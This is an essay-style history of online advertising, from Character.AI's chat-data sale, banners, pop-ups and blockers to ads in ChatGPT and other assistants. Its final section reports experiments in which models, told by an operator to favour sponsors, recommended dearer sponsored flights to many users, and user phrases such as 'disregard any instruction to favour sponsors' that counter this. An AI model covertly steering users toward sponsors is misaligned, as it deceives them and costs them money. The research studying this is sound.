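The first bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs, offered $10 million. It was one day old when Character.AI chose it, and the contract named no investors, though the company later disclosed that an investment firm, Octave Advisors, was behind it. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the chats would move without further consent from users and that the privacy promises would end when the sale closed. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) adds that users could not delete their data before the transfer and that nothing prevented the buyer from reselling the data.

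In November the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, arguing that state law barred the sale of users' personal information, above all chats by minors and chats with sensitive content. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that they also pointed to Character.AI's privacy policy, which read "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". They wanted the court to exclude at least children's conversations and other sensitive data.

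Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. Disney is buying other assets, including a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property, for $20 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. The new owner would run the platform and receive its data so that users could keep their characters and chat histories. Accounts registered to under-18s, and their data, would not be transferred. That meets one of the states' main demands, although the data of a child who had given a false age could still be transferred.

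The company's argument has some merit. Toysmart's customers lost nothing when the list disappeared, but many Character.AI users would be upset to lose conversations they return to every day. Still, the company could let people keep their chats by asking each user before the transfer.

Character.AI's sale roughly meets the first two of the FTC's conditions from 2000, because the company is selling the platform as a whole to a buyer that plans to run it. On the terms reported in November, the buyer did not have to follow the old privacy policy. The December statement describes the buyer as committed to the same privacy standards, but that is weaker than a court order. Unless the judge adds one, adult users of Character.AI will have less protection than the Toysmart settlement offered, though they have told the company far more about themselves than a record of toy purchases would show. The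 court is due to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December 2026.

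## Banner ads, pop-ups and paid search listings

Companies built most of this tracking to sell advertising, but the first big advertisers on the web advertised without it. On 27 October 1994 the technology magazine Wired opened a website, HotWired, with about a dozen banners, which were long, thin pictures across the top of a page that readers could click to reach another page. A directory called Global Network Navigator had sold a link to a law firm the year before, but HotWired brought in large brands such as AT&T, Volvo and Club Med. Internet History Podcast's *This Is The’s World’s First Banner Ad* (2014) collects the memories of the people who made the HotWired banners.

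Louis Rossetto, Wired's co-founder, agreed to HotWired only if it paid for itself from the start. Nobody could yet take card payments safely on the web, and the staff saw no sense in charging the magazine's subscribers twice, so Andrew Anker, who wrote the business plan, settled on advertising.

Each advertiser had one section of the site. Volvo had a travel section called On the Road, where every reader saw the same Volvo banner, even after reloading the page. The staff wrote the banners into the pages by hand. No outside company chose the advertisement, and no cookie tracked the reader.

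The best-known banner was AT&T's, which read "Have you ever clicked your mouse right HERE?" followed by "You will". It had no AT&T logo and led to a map with links to the websites of museums such as the Louvre. Accounts of its click rate differ. The founder of the agency behind it gave 44% in Digiday's *How the Banner Ad Was Born*, while CBS News (2009) repeated a claim of 78%. Joe McCambley, who worked on the banner, remembers a rate around 80% for two or three weeks, then a couple of months in the 40s. These are all recollections from fifteen or more years later, and Anker says he doesn't remember the number.

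The high click rate reported for the first banner did not last. *Effects of Configuration and Exposure Levels on Responses to Web Advertisements* (Chandon, Chtourou and Fortin, 2003) cites Nielsen figures for the average banner of 2.5% in 1995 and 0.34% in March 2000, or about one click in 300 showings. The early rates were not a fair baseline. Otto Timmons, another of the banner's makers, says people did not know it was an advertisement, and HotWired's head of sales suspected that many of the clicks came from business people studying how web advertising worked. But advertisers who had heard of the 44% rate wanted something harder to ignore.

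### An advertisement in its own window

In the 1990s, Ethan Zuckerman worked at Tripod, a company that let people publish their own web pages for free. Many of its users were students without credit cards, so Tripod put advertisements on their pages instead of charging them, according to The History of the Web. The advertisers could not choose which pages they appeared on. In a 2014 essay for The Atlantic, Zuckerman recalled that a big car company "freaked out" when it found its banner on a page celebrating anal sex (quoted in TheBlaze's *Sorry creator of pop up ads apologizes for his invention*, 2014). Zuckerman responded with a short script that opened the advertisement in a separate small window, so that it seemed less like part of the page.

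The script used a command in JavaScript, the programming language that Netscape had added to its browser in 1995. A page could include it like this:

```
<body onload="window.open('http://ads.example/car.html', 'ad',
                          'width=400,height=300')">
```

"onload" makes the browser run the command once the page has loaded. The browser then opens a window of the given size and requests the advertisement from ads.example. The command has many legitimate uses, such as showing a help page beside a half-completed form, and browsers of the time ran it regardless of what triggered it.

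Tripod had solved the car company's problem and kept its pages free. The History of the Web points out that users also got a clear separation between the page and the advertisement. However, they had an extra window to close.

### Pop-unders, loops and tricks

With two more commands, a script could push the new window behind the one the user was reading:

```
w = window.open('http://ads.example/car.html', 'ad');
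w.blur();         // take attention away from the new window
window.focus();   // bring the original window back to the front
```

Users found a pop-under ad only when they closed or moved their other windows, and by then they could hardly tell which site had opened it.

A script could also run when someone left a page, so closing one window could open two more and trap the user in a loop. In 2001 the FTC sued John Zuccarini, who had registered thousands of misspelt versions of popular web addresses and opened many advertising windows for people who mistyped the real ones. The next year a court ordered him to give up nearly $1.9 million. Other advertisers used fake "close" buttons that opened another advertisement or started a download.

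Some pop-ups came from adware on people's own computers rather than from websites. These programs, often installed along with free software, tracked which sites people visited and opened advertisements for competitors. The contact lens retailer 1-800 Contacts sued one adware company, WhenU, over pop-ups that appeared when people visited the retailer's site, and lost its trademark claim on appeal in 2005.

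Deceptive ads attracted clicks. Chandon and colleagues examined 1,258 advertising placements that a large agency made for 77 clients over a year. Size and movement both affected the click rate, but "trick banners", which pass themselves off as something else, such as a message from the computer, had the strongest effect. Pop-ups also got clicks at first, according to The History of the Web, because people struggled to close them. Advertisers mistook these clicks for interest and bought more pop-ups.

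### Blocking windows that nobody asked for

To stop pop-ups, a browser has to distinguish unwanted windows from wanted ones. The Norwegian browser Opera was the first of the better-known browsers with a blocker. Mozilla, the open-source project behind Netscape's later browsers, included one in version 1.0 in June 2002. Mozilla's filter blocked any window that a script opened while a page was loading or closing, or after a timer ran out.

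Test versions of Mozilla already had this filter, but the New York Times' site got past it before version 1.0 came out, according to Mozilla's public log of the problem, *Web sites can create pop-up windows using img onload*. The site had attached the command to an image, so the window opened when the picture finished loading, which the filter did not check for. Robert Ginda, the programmer who wrote a quick fix, thought the workaround might have been "dumb luck". His fix blocked any window that opened more than a set time after a mouse click, but it never reached the browser's ordinary settings menu, and complaints kept arriving.

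Others on the log objected to blocking tricks one at a time. One listed the settings Mozilla would need under that approach, including one for images, one for embedded pages and one for mouse movements. Jamie Zawinski, a former Netscape programmer, proposed instead that a script be allowed to open a window only as the direct result of a click. Mozilla developers took this up in a separate request, *pop-up blocking should use a whitelist of allowed times*, and it became the usual rule. Browsers today let a script open a window in response to a click or key press, but not when a page loads, a picture arrives or a timer ends.

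Commercial interests delayed pop-up blocking in Netscape for a few months. Netscape belonged to AOL, which sold pop-ups, and left Mozilla's blocker out of Netscape 7.0. In Neowin's *Dodging pop ups with Mozilla*, an analyst compared including it to a television network selling a recorder that skips commercials. But AOL's subscribers disliked pop-ups too. In October 2002 AOL said its new version would no longer show pop-ups from outside companies, and Netscape added the blocker in December, according to InternetNews' *Are Pop-Ups Doomed?* (2002).

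| Date | Browser | Change |
|---|---|---|
| June 2002 | Mozilla 1.0 | Offers a blocker |
| August 2002 | Netscape 7.0 | Leaves the blocker out |
| December 2002 | Netscape 7.01 | Adds it |
| August 2004 | Internet Explorer, with Windows XP Service Pack 2 | Turns a blocker on by default |
| November 2004 | Firefox 1.0 | Turns a blocker on by default |

The last two rows mattered most, because most people used Internet Explorer. When Microsoft confirmed its plans in November 2003, it hadn't decided whether to turn the blocker on by default. Nate Elliott of Jupiter Research said in InternetNews' *An End to Pop-ups?* (2003) that doing so "would effectively kill pop-up advertising on the Web".

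The rule worked because a browser only has to check whether the user has just clicked, not whether the window holds an advertisement. Mistakes are also easy to correct, since the browser can show a notice and let the user allow the site. Unlike third-party cookies, pop-ups had few determined defenders. Everyone could see them, so a blocker was an easy way to win users, and by late 2003 both Google and Yahoo were offering one in their browser toolbars (InternetNews' *Yahoo! Joins Cadre Speeding Demise of Pop-Ups*). Advertisers also had other formats to move to, whereas the advertising networks of 1997 had nothing that could replace the third-party cookie.

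ZKM's *Popup blocking becomes default in major browsers*, part of an art centre's record of vanished web technology, records that the rule silently broke artworks made of cascading windows, notably those by the duo JODI. Advertisers also adapted. Brockmeier (2005), in *Blocking popups in FireFox*, reported that some sites had begun to get windows past the blocker. A simpler method was to wait for the user to click anywhere on the page, even to select some text, and then open the window. A request for Mozilla's developers to prevent this, *Stop sites from opening popup or popunder windows*, has been open since 2010. Pop-unders were easier to stop. Firefox ignored the command that sent a window to the back, and in 2012 the developers of WebKit, the software inside Safari, proposed copying the restriction (WebKit's *Match Firefox restrictions to window.blur and window.focus*).

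### Overlays and the Better Ads Standards

Most of the nuisance moved into the page itself as overlays, which are boxes that a script draws on top of the text. An overlay looks much like a pop-up, but it doesn't open a new window for the browser to block. Sites also use overlays for login forms, newsletter sign-ups and cookie banners, which a browser can't easily tell from advertisements.

The industry's answer was to judge advertisements by how much they annoy people. The Coalition for Better Ads, a group of advertisers, publishers and technology companies that includes Google, surveyed more than 25,000 people and published its first Better Ads Standards in 2017. On desktop computers the standards rule out four kinds:

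- pop-ups, including those inside the page
- videos that play with sound by themselves
- full-page advertisements with a countdown before the page appears
- large advertisements that stay on the screen as the reader scrolls

The list for phones is longer and also covers flashing animation and pages that are more than 30% advertising.

Chrome began enforcing the standards in North America and Europe in February 2018 and worldwide in July 2019. Google reviews a sample of a site's pages and warns the owner if too many break the standards. If the owner doesn't fix them within 30 days, Chrome blocks every advertisement on the site, even those that meet the standards. This gives owners a strong reason to comply, and Google reported at the launch that 42% of the failing sites had already made changes. The standards don't cover tracking, so an advertisement can meet them all and still track the reader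 from site to site. Google, which enforces the standards, also has a large advertising business.

People who want to block all advertising use an extension, a small program added to the browser. Older extensions could inspect each request and decide whether to stop it. Google has replaced this in Chrome with a system in which extensions mostly give the browser a list of rules in advance. Google argued that the older kind was a security risk, which is reasonable, since it could see everything the user loaded. Critics replied that advertisers can change their methods faster than blockers can change their rules. Since mid-2025 Chrome has no longer run the full version of uBlock Origin, a popular blocker, though users can install a reduced version. Firefox still runs the full one.

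### What an annoying advertisement costs

A publisher knows what an advertiser pays but not how many readers an ad drives away. *The Cost of Annoying Ads* (Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, 2013) measured this loss with paid online workers.

The researchers first needed to know which advertisements were annoying. They took 72 animated advertisements and made a still copy of each from its final frame. They kept answers from 141 people, who rated a selection of these. The 21 most annoying advertisements were all animated, and the 24 least annoying were all still. When asked for reasons, most people complained about movement, but some objected to the logic of the advertisements. One wrote of an advertisement for online classes, "A dancing wizard has nothing to do with going to school."

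In the main experiment, 1,223 other workers sorted emails into categories such as spam and personal, and could stop whenever they liked. One group saw two of the ten most annoying ads beside each email, another saw two of the ten least annoying, and a third saw no ads. The researchers also varied the pay between 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 cents an email to measure how much extra money it took to keep people working.

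| Advertisements beside the email | Emails viewed, compared with annoying advertisements | Extra pay needed to make up the difference, per thousand emails |
|---|---|---|
| Least annoying | 19% more | $1.15 |
| None | 25% more | $1.53 |

Goldstein and colleagues worked out the last column as follows. At the middle rate of pay, people without advertisements viewed 12.68 more emails each than people with annoying ones. A raise of 0.2 cents an email produced 16.58 more emails on average. The raise needed for 12.68 more is therefore:

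```
0.2 cents x 12.68 / 16.58 = 0.153 cents an email, or $1.53 a thousand
```

The difference between mild advertisements and none was not statistically significant. Annoying advertisements also seem to have made people less accurate at the task, with scores two or three percentage points lower than those of the other groups.

Suri said in Microsoft's *The Dollar Cost of Annoying Display Ads* that, at market rates, running the bad advertisements would have lost money compared with showing none. But the $1.53 is the cost per thousand pages, and a publisher would be paid for two advertisements on each page. The break-even price is therefore about 77 cents per thousand showings of each advertisement. Some of the cheapest advertising probably sold for less than that, but plenty sold for more.

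The workers could easily switch to another task, as a reader can leave one news site for another, but people rarely change email providers because of an annoying advertisement. The advertisements also stayed in the margins, so the experiment does not directly show how people respond to pop-ups. However, *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* describes similar results from a real site. In three natural experiments on Yahoo's front page, covering about 10 million people, users avoided Yahoo after it had shown them intrusive advertisements.

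Publishers may run such advertisements anyway because their sales staff earn commission on each sale and are not responsible for lost readers. Advertisers can also benefit. Goldstein and colleagues cite a field experiment by Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker in which intrusive advertisements, including pop-ups, made people more inclined to buy. The effect reversed when the advertisement also matched the subject of the page.

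### Paid listings in search results

Search engines could interest people in advertisements without interrupting them, because a search shows what someone wants at that moment. Bruner (2005), in *The Decade in Online Advertising*, a history published by DoubleClick, traces the idea to 1995, when the search engine InfoSeek began to match banners to search words. Open Text, another search engine, then tried selling places in the search results, but dropped the plan after users protested.

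GoTo.com made paid search listings work in 1998. Advertisers bid for a search word, GoTo listed them in order of their bids, and they paid only when someone clicked. If three florists bid 50, 40 and 30 cents for "roses", the highest bidder got the top place and paid up to 50 cents for each visitor. GoTo labelled the paid listings, and Bruner thinks the clear labels helped it succeed where Open Text had failed. GoTo later changed its name to Overture, and Yahoo bought it.

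Google's version, from 2002, also took into account how often people clicked. Suppose the first florist's advertisement gets one click in every 100 showings at 50 cents a click, and the third florist's gets three at 30 cents. The first earns Google 50 cents per 100 showings and the third earns 90, so the third florist is listed first despite bidding less. This gives advertisers a reason to be relevant, which pop-ups did not. Google also kept these advertisements separate from its ordinary results. By the first half of 2004, search advertising accounted for 40% of American online advertising spending.

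Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, warned in an appendix to their 1998 paper, *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, that a search engine funded by advertising would naturally favour advertisers over users. They gave the example of a major search engine that did not show a large airline's home page when people searched for the airline's name, a search for which the airline had bought an expensive advertisement. A better search engine would have made the advertisement unnecessary, so the company running it had a reason not to improve it. Brin and Page thought selling places in the results was worse, because users cannot tell who has paid. Google began selling advertisements within about two years of the paper.

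Labels deal with part of this problem. In 2001 Commercial Alert, a consumer group, complained to the FTC that several search engines were mixing paid listings into their results. FTC staff wrote to search companies in June 2002, advising them to label paid listings clearly and prominently. They wrote again in June 2013, to seven general search engines and seventeen specialised ones, because the labels had become less noticeable. Some search engines marked advertisements with a background so pale that many people could not see it on their screens. The staff recommended stronger shading, a visible border, or both, with a plain label close to the advertisement.

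Less than a year later, Google removed the shading and put a small yellow "Ad" label beside each advertisement. The FTC's letters were advice about an existing law against deception, so to enforce them the agency would have had to prove that a particular design misled people. A label also would not address the airline case, because it shows which listings someone paid for but not whether the search engine has made the unpaid ones less useful.

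### Advertising as the web's "original sin"

The apology for the pop-up was a small part of Zuckerman's 2014 essay, in which he called advertising the original sin of the web. Benton's *The Internet's Original Sin* summarises his four objections to it. Online advertising is hard to imagine without surveillance. It rewards pages that attract clicks over pages that make people think. It concentrates the web, because advertisers want large audiences. Attempts to soften these effects have bad consequences of their own.

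The first objection rests on what Zuckerman calls "investor storytime". A new company with no profits has to persuade investors that its advertisements will one day be worth more than other companies'. Zuckerman told NPR that Facebook already knows a great deal about its users, so the newcomer has to promise to learn even more (WUWM's *Pop-Up Ad Man 'Fesses To An Internet 'Sin'*). Tripod had similarly analysed its users' home pages to target advertisements, and Zuckerman credits this with getting the company bought (Digiday's *Is advertising really the Web’s ‘original sin’?*).

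One argument for advertising is that it let people use sites they could not have paid for. A student with no credit card could publish a page on Tripod in the 1990s, and the site later became popular in developing countries. Even a cheap subscription would have shut many of these users out. Digital Tonto's *Whats wrong with the internet* argues that advertising thrives because people prefer it to paying. People do seem reluctant to pay, and Bruner notes that many early sites tried charging and gave up. But this is weak evidence that people accept surveillance, because they could see the price of a subscription but not how much they were being tracked.

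HotWired's banners also suggest that the first objection is too broad. They funded articles without any record of who read them, and search advertising became the largest part of the market by matching ads to the words people had just typed, which does not require a profile either. Newspapers and home pages lack this advantage, however, because someone reading the news has not said they want to buy anything, and it was these sites that came to depend on third-party cookies.

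Zuckerman suggested subscriptions, donations and very small payments per page as alternatives to advertising, and offered to pay $5 a year for Twitter. None of the three alternatives was practical when HotWired opened, but all were by 2014. The interviewer, Robert Siegel, asked whether a company funded by subscriptions wouldn't still want to know all it could about its customers. Zuckerman thought it would have less reason to, but conceded that the web would probably need some regulation as well.

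## Advertising in AI assistants

AI companies have much the same problem that HotWired and Tripod had in the 1990s, because their assistants cost a lot to run and most users pay nothing. In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called advertising in AI "uniquely unsettling", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model*. On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would put advertisements in ChatGPT, two days after Google had said it had no current plans for them in its Gemini app (Fortune, 2026). Testing began in the United States on 9 February. The time between Altman's remark and the tests was about as long as Brin and Page took to go from warning against search advertising to selling it.

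### How ChatGPT chooses an advertisement

An advertisement in ChatGPT is a box below the answer, labeled as sponsored. It holds the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a little text, a picture and a link. OpenAI shows these boxes to adults on the Free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States. The more expensive plans and temporary chats have no advertisements.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), explained that the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past interactions with ads. Someone who asks about recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. The memory that spares users from repeating themselves therefore also helps determine which ads they see. Users can turn off this personalisation, and OpenAI then chooses ads based on the current conversation and basic facts such as language and rough location.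 According to *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's user guide, the company did not at first offer personalised ads in most of Europe.

Advertisers on GoTo.com could buy the word "roses", whereas advertisers on ChatGPT write "context hints" that describe the kinds of conversation where their product might fit. OpenAI's software then determines whether a particular conversation qualifies. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model infers what the user wants from several messages and runs the auction.

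OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, a guide for advertisers, describes a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In the textbook version, the software multiplies each bid by a relevance score, much as Google's search auction took clicks into account, and the winner pays the lowest price that would still have won. Suppose a user asks for a week of quick dinners and two companies bid for the box:

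```
               Bid per click    Relevance    Bid x relevance
Meal kit           $3.00           0.8            2.4   (wins)
Supermarket        $4.00           0.5            2.0

Price the meal-kit company pays:  2.0 / 0.8 = $2.50 a click
```

The numbers are invented, though OpenAI suggests starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. An advertiser in such an auction has little reason to bid less than a click is worth to it, because the runner-up's bid sets the price.

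ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly. In May, OpenAI announced in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) that companies could buy ads without going through its sales staff. By 31 August, advertising income had reached an annual rate of $1 billion. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI also announced a test in October of ads with several pictures that appear while ChatGPT is drawing an image for the user. At the end of the month, Schwartz (2026) reported a wider standard ad box in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion & More*.

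### What outsiders can check

OpenAI has promised to label ads, keep them from influencing answers, give advertisers only totals such as views and clicks, and keep ads out of sensitive conversations. Outsiders can test some of these promises.

| Promise | What an outsider can check | What an outsider can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Ads are labelled and separate from the answer | All of it, by looking | Nothing important |
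| Ads don't influence answers | Whether answers differ between accounts with and without ads | Whether advertising income affects how OpenAI trains the model |
| Advertisers see only totals | The reports that advertisers receive | What OpenAI itself keeps and infers |
| No ads near sensitive topics | What appears beside test questions | How often the software misjudges real conversations |

OpenAI's most important promise about advertising is that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI runs the ads on separate systems, and by default ChatGPT cannot see which ad a user has been shown. This helps prevent answers that praise the product advertised below them. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights objects that users cannot check whether OpenAI has adjusted the model to favour some products.

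Free users can switch ads off if they accept fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation, so a researcher could partly test whether ads affect answers by asking the same questions many times from accounts with and without ads. This would detect a change that happens only when ads are on, but would miss a bias in a model that both accounts use, which is the modern form of Brin and Page's worry about the airline.

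The promise about advertisers covers data that leaves OpenAI, but OpenAI also receives data from advertisers. They can install OpenAI's Pixel to measure what people do after a click, and *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes new links that help them send sales records from their existing systems. OpenAI may therefore learn what someone bought as well as what they asked. Advertisers can also learn about users from clicks. A company can write one advertisement for conversations about debt and another for conversations about holidays, and put a different code in each link. When a visitor arrives, the company can make a good guess at the subject of the chat without reading it.

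OpenAI has reworded its limits on ads near sensitive topics since the launch. In February it ruled out ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". Its user guide now refers to "personal health". The 20 November version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) bars ads in conversations about a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend, and in conversations that reveal grief, loneliness, serious money trouble or emotional dependence on ChatGPT. A passing mention does not exclude a conversation. Approved American companies may now advertise hospitals, medical tests, health insurance, credit cards and personal loans. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to the rules between March and August.

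The newer rule is arguably more sensible, because a ban on everything to do with health would cover a question about running shoes. It is also harder to check. The prompt "pregnancy test near me" from the tracking study looks like a health topic under the February wording, but under the November wording, whether the ban applies depends on whether the software classifies the prompt as disclosing something sensitive about the user.

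OpenAI is also arranging for DoubleVerify and IAS, two firms that check where advertisements appear, to assess whether the surrounding conversations suit the brands. These checks address advertisers' concerns, like those of the car company at Tripod, rather than users' concerns. On user trust, OpenAI has reported its own figures, saying in March that it saw "no impact on consumer trust metrics" after about six weeks.

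### Google, Microsoft and the assistants without ads

Google and Microsoft both put ads in their AI products before OpenAI did. Google began showing them on desktop in May 2025 around AI Overviews, the summaries its model writes above search results, and had added eleven countries by December (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026, *Just Ask for a Table*). *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compares what each company had documented by May 2026.

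| Assistant | Documented position |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled box below the answer, on the Free and Go plans |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads above, below and in some countries inside the summary, for all users |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, with a generated remark on how they relate to the conversation |
| Meta AI | No disclosed paid placement in chats, but conversations may influence ads on Meta's other services |
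| Perplexity | Product listings that users can buy from; advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | No sponsored links, no advertiser influence on answers, no unrequested product placements |

Google draws these ads from its ordinary search campaigns, so a florist who already advertises there may appear beside an AI summary without buying anything new. Microsoft's introductory remark is hard to classify as either an advertisement or an answer, because the assistant's software generates the explanation of why the user might want the product.

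Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has made the broadest promise about advertising. An outsider can easily confirm that Claude shows no ad boxes, but can't inspect its answers any better than OpenAI's. The main difference is that a company with no advertisers has less reason to bias its answers. Such promises can also change, as DoubleClick's privacy policy did in 1999.

### Who sees the ads, and how many

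Outside researchers have started to measure advertising on ChatGPT. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) discusses an audit of who sees the ads. The three had published the underlying study, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, with Ro Encarnación in August, and Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes that study in some detail.

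The team created 91 accounts that imitated people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-up. They ran 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. About 57% of the ads came from retail and information companies. The ads were clearly separate from the answers, so outside researchers have confirmed that OpenAI kept its promise to separate them.

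Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to receive ads. The odds of seeing one (the chance of an ad divided by the chance of none) fell by about 2% for each extra $1,000 of median household income. That sounds small but compounds to a large difference:

```
Neighbourhood $50,000 richer:   0.98^50 = 0.36
```

If the pattern holds across the range, an account from the richer neighbourhood has about a third of the odds. The study doesn't show why. Advertisers might target certain places, or the system might respond to something else about the accounts. The researchers found no significant link with race, but cautioned that their sample was too small to settle the question.

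Most other counts come from the marketing trade. Evertune, which sells a marketing platform for AI, found ads in about 13% of the more than 400,000 ChatGPT responses it reviewed, as Robinson (2026) reported for the company in *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*. The academic audit collected fewer than three ads per hundred conversations. These figures can both be right, because the rate depends heavily on what people ask. In Evertune's data from June, prompts about games had the lowest rate, 6.7%. In September, Southern (2026) reported a rate of 47% for gaming chats by Americans on desktop computers in *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows*. Advertising to gamers may have increased over the summer, but the two counts cover different conversations, so they don't establish a trend.

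*Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) reported on five shopping categories in November, with most of the ads in apparel and electronics. It makes sense that advertisers start where people are about to buy something. A count based on shopping questions will therefore overstate how often someone sees an ad while asking about history homework.

### Ads as payment for free access

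OpenAI's main argument for advertising is that it funds access for people who don't pay. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) used card records covering 174 million American consumers and found that about 2.9% were paying for at least one major AI service in April 2026. Subscribers were more common among the young and the better-off. Some others would presumably pay if there were no free version, but a paid-only service would still shut out many people, just as a paid-only Tripod would have shut out students without credit cards.

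OpenAI also offers a free version without ads, which most sites that depended on advertising never did. Users who choose it get fewer messages and tools. But ads are on by default, and going by Merriman's 99% figure, few people would change that.

Advertising income is still small relative to the number of users. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) gave the annual rate of $1 billion alongside more than 1 billion weekly users, or under a dollar a year per user. That understates the income from each user who sees ads, since many of the billion paid for a plan without ads or lived in countries that did not have them yet. Even so, it is small next to the $96 a year that a Go subscription costs. OpenAI has good reason to try to earn more from each user, and its August announcement mentioned exploring "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. Zuckerman's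 account of web companies repeatedly promising investors better advertising applies fairly well here.

*Advertising Will Change AI* (2026), an essay from the Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC, argues that the advertiser becomes "a second customer" with more money than the user, and that the AI developer then starts to shape its users to suit advertisers. But OpenAI currently also earns money from subscriptions, business contracts and fees from developers, so it has more reason to protect users' trust than a site funded only by ads.

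*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model in which advertising can bring useful service to more people while leaving others worse off, including some who pay to avoid ads. The model assumes that a single company chooses each plan's quality, price and number of ads. Improving a plan with ads earns the company more, because a more capable assistant understands better what the user wants and can match ads more closely. But it also gives subscribers a reason to leave the expensive plan. Plans in the middle of the range can end up with lower quality than if the company sold only subscriptions.

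The assumption of a single company is strong. Egan and colleagues found that AI providers keep only 20% to 45% of their customers from one year to the next, and that customers switch more when a rival releases a major model. A company that made its middle plans noticeably worse would probably lose customers, but competition protects users much less from changes they cannot notice.

### A box, a paid mention or an instruction

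There are at least three ways to bring a sponsor into a conversation with an assistant.

| Design | What the user sees | Who writes about the product | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled box | An advertisement beside the answer | The advertiser | OpenAI, Google and Microsoft |
| Paid mention | A product named in the answer itself, with or without a label | The model | No major company has documented using it |
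| Sponsor instruction | What looks like ordinary advice | The model, after the operator has told it to favour a sponsor | No major assistant admits to it, but any business that builds a chatbot could do it |

The FTC advises search companies to label paid listings clearly and set them apart. This advice works well for ads in a labelled box, but it is hard to apply when a sponsor has affected which facts an answer includes, because there is no single sentence to label.

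Researchers have already proposed ways to sell paid mentions in AI answers. Qiu and Mei describe one proposal in which advertisers bid to influence each word or part of a word the model produces, and another in which they bid for a place in each segment of the answer. Qiu and Mei found no public sign of a company running such an auction.

They define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

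```
Influence =   chance of recommending the product, with the commercial change
            - chance of recommending the product, without it
```

This definition covers paid mentions and less obvious changes, such as leaving out a product's faults. A user sees only one answer, and outside a laboratory usually only the company can compare answers produced with and without advertising, so the most useful evidence comes from experiments.

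Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Ads that Talk Back*, built a chatbot that wrote personalised advertisements into its answers and studied people's reactions. How well the advertising worked differed greatly between the larger model, GPT-4o, and the smaller GPT-3.5. Many participants detected the ads, apparently because the chatbot behaved differently from the ChatGPT they knew, and the researchers expected detection to become harder if a mainstream chatbot adopted the practice. Far more people asked the chatbot about the ads, or told it to stop, than clicked the link that explained them. Letting users control ads through the conversation might therefore help more than adding another link.

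Software can detect paid mentions fairly reliably when the ad is a distinct piece of text. Qiu and Mei cite a 2024 study by Schmidt and colleagues in which trained classifiers identified generated ads with few false positives or false negatives. But these classifiers detect inserted promotion, so they would have little to detect in an answer that merely described one product more warmly than another.

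### A dearer flight to Mumbai

Wu and co-authors (2026) tested the sponsor instruction on 23 models. Maier and colleagues, who repeated the work, describe the design. The model plays an assistant on a flight-booking site. In the system prompt, a set of instructions hidden from the user, the operator mentions a sponsorship agreement with three randomly chosen airlines. A user asks for help getting to Mumbai. The model can choose between two flights with similar schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and another for $500 to $700.

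Most of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. They recommended it to 64.1% of users the prompt presented as well-off and 48.6% of those it presented as poorer.

Maier and colleagues ran the test 100 times on each of twelve models. Ten were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the other two were OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. The absolute figures are uncertain because they depend on another model to classify each reply. The same 1,000 replies gave 47% with one classifying model and 71% with another.

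A separate test on GPT-3.5 Turbo varied the site's commission and the user's wealth. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% moved the rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 moved it by about 80 points. The model seems to have responded mainly to whether the user could afford the flight. This is a little reassuring, though rich travellers don't benefit from paying double either.

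The researchers also tried adding a short sentence to the user's request:

| What the user adds | Sponsored flight, ten open-weight models | Sponsored flight, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
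| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

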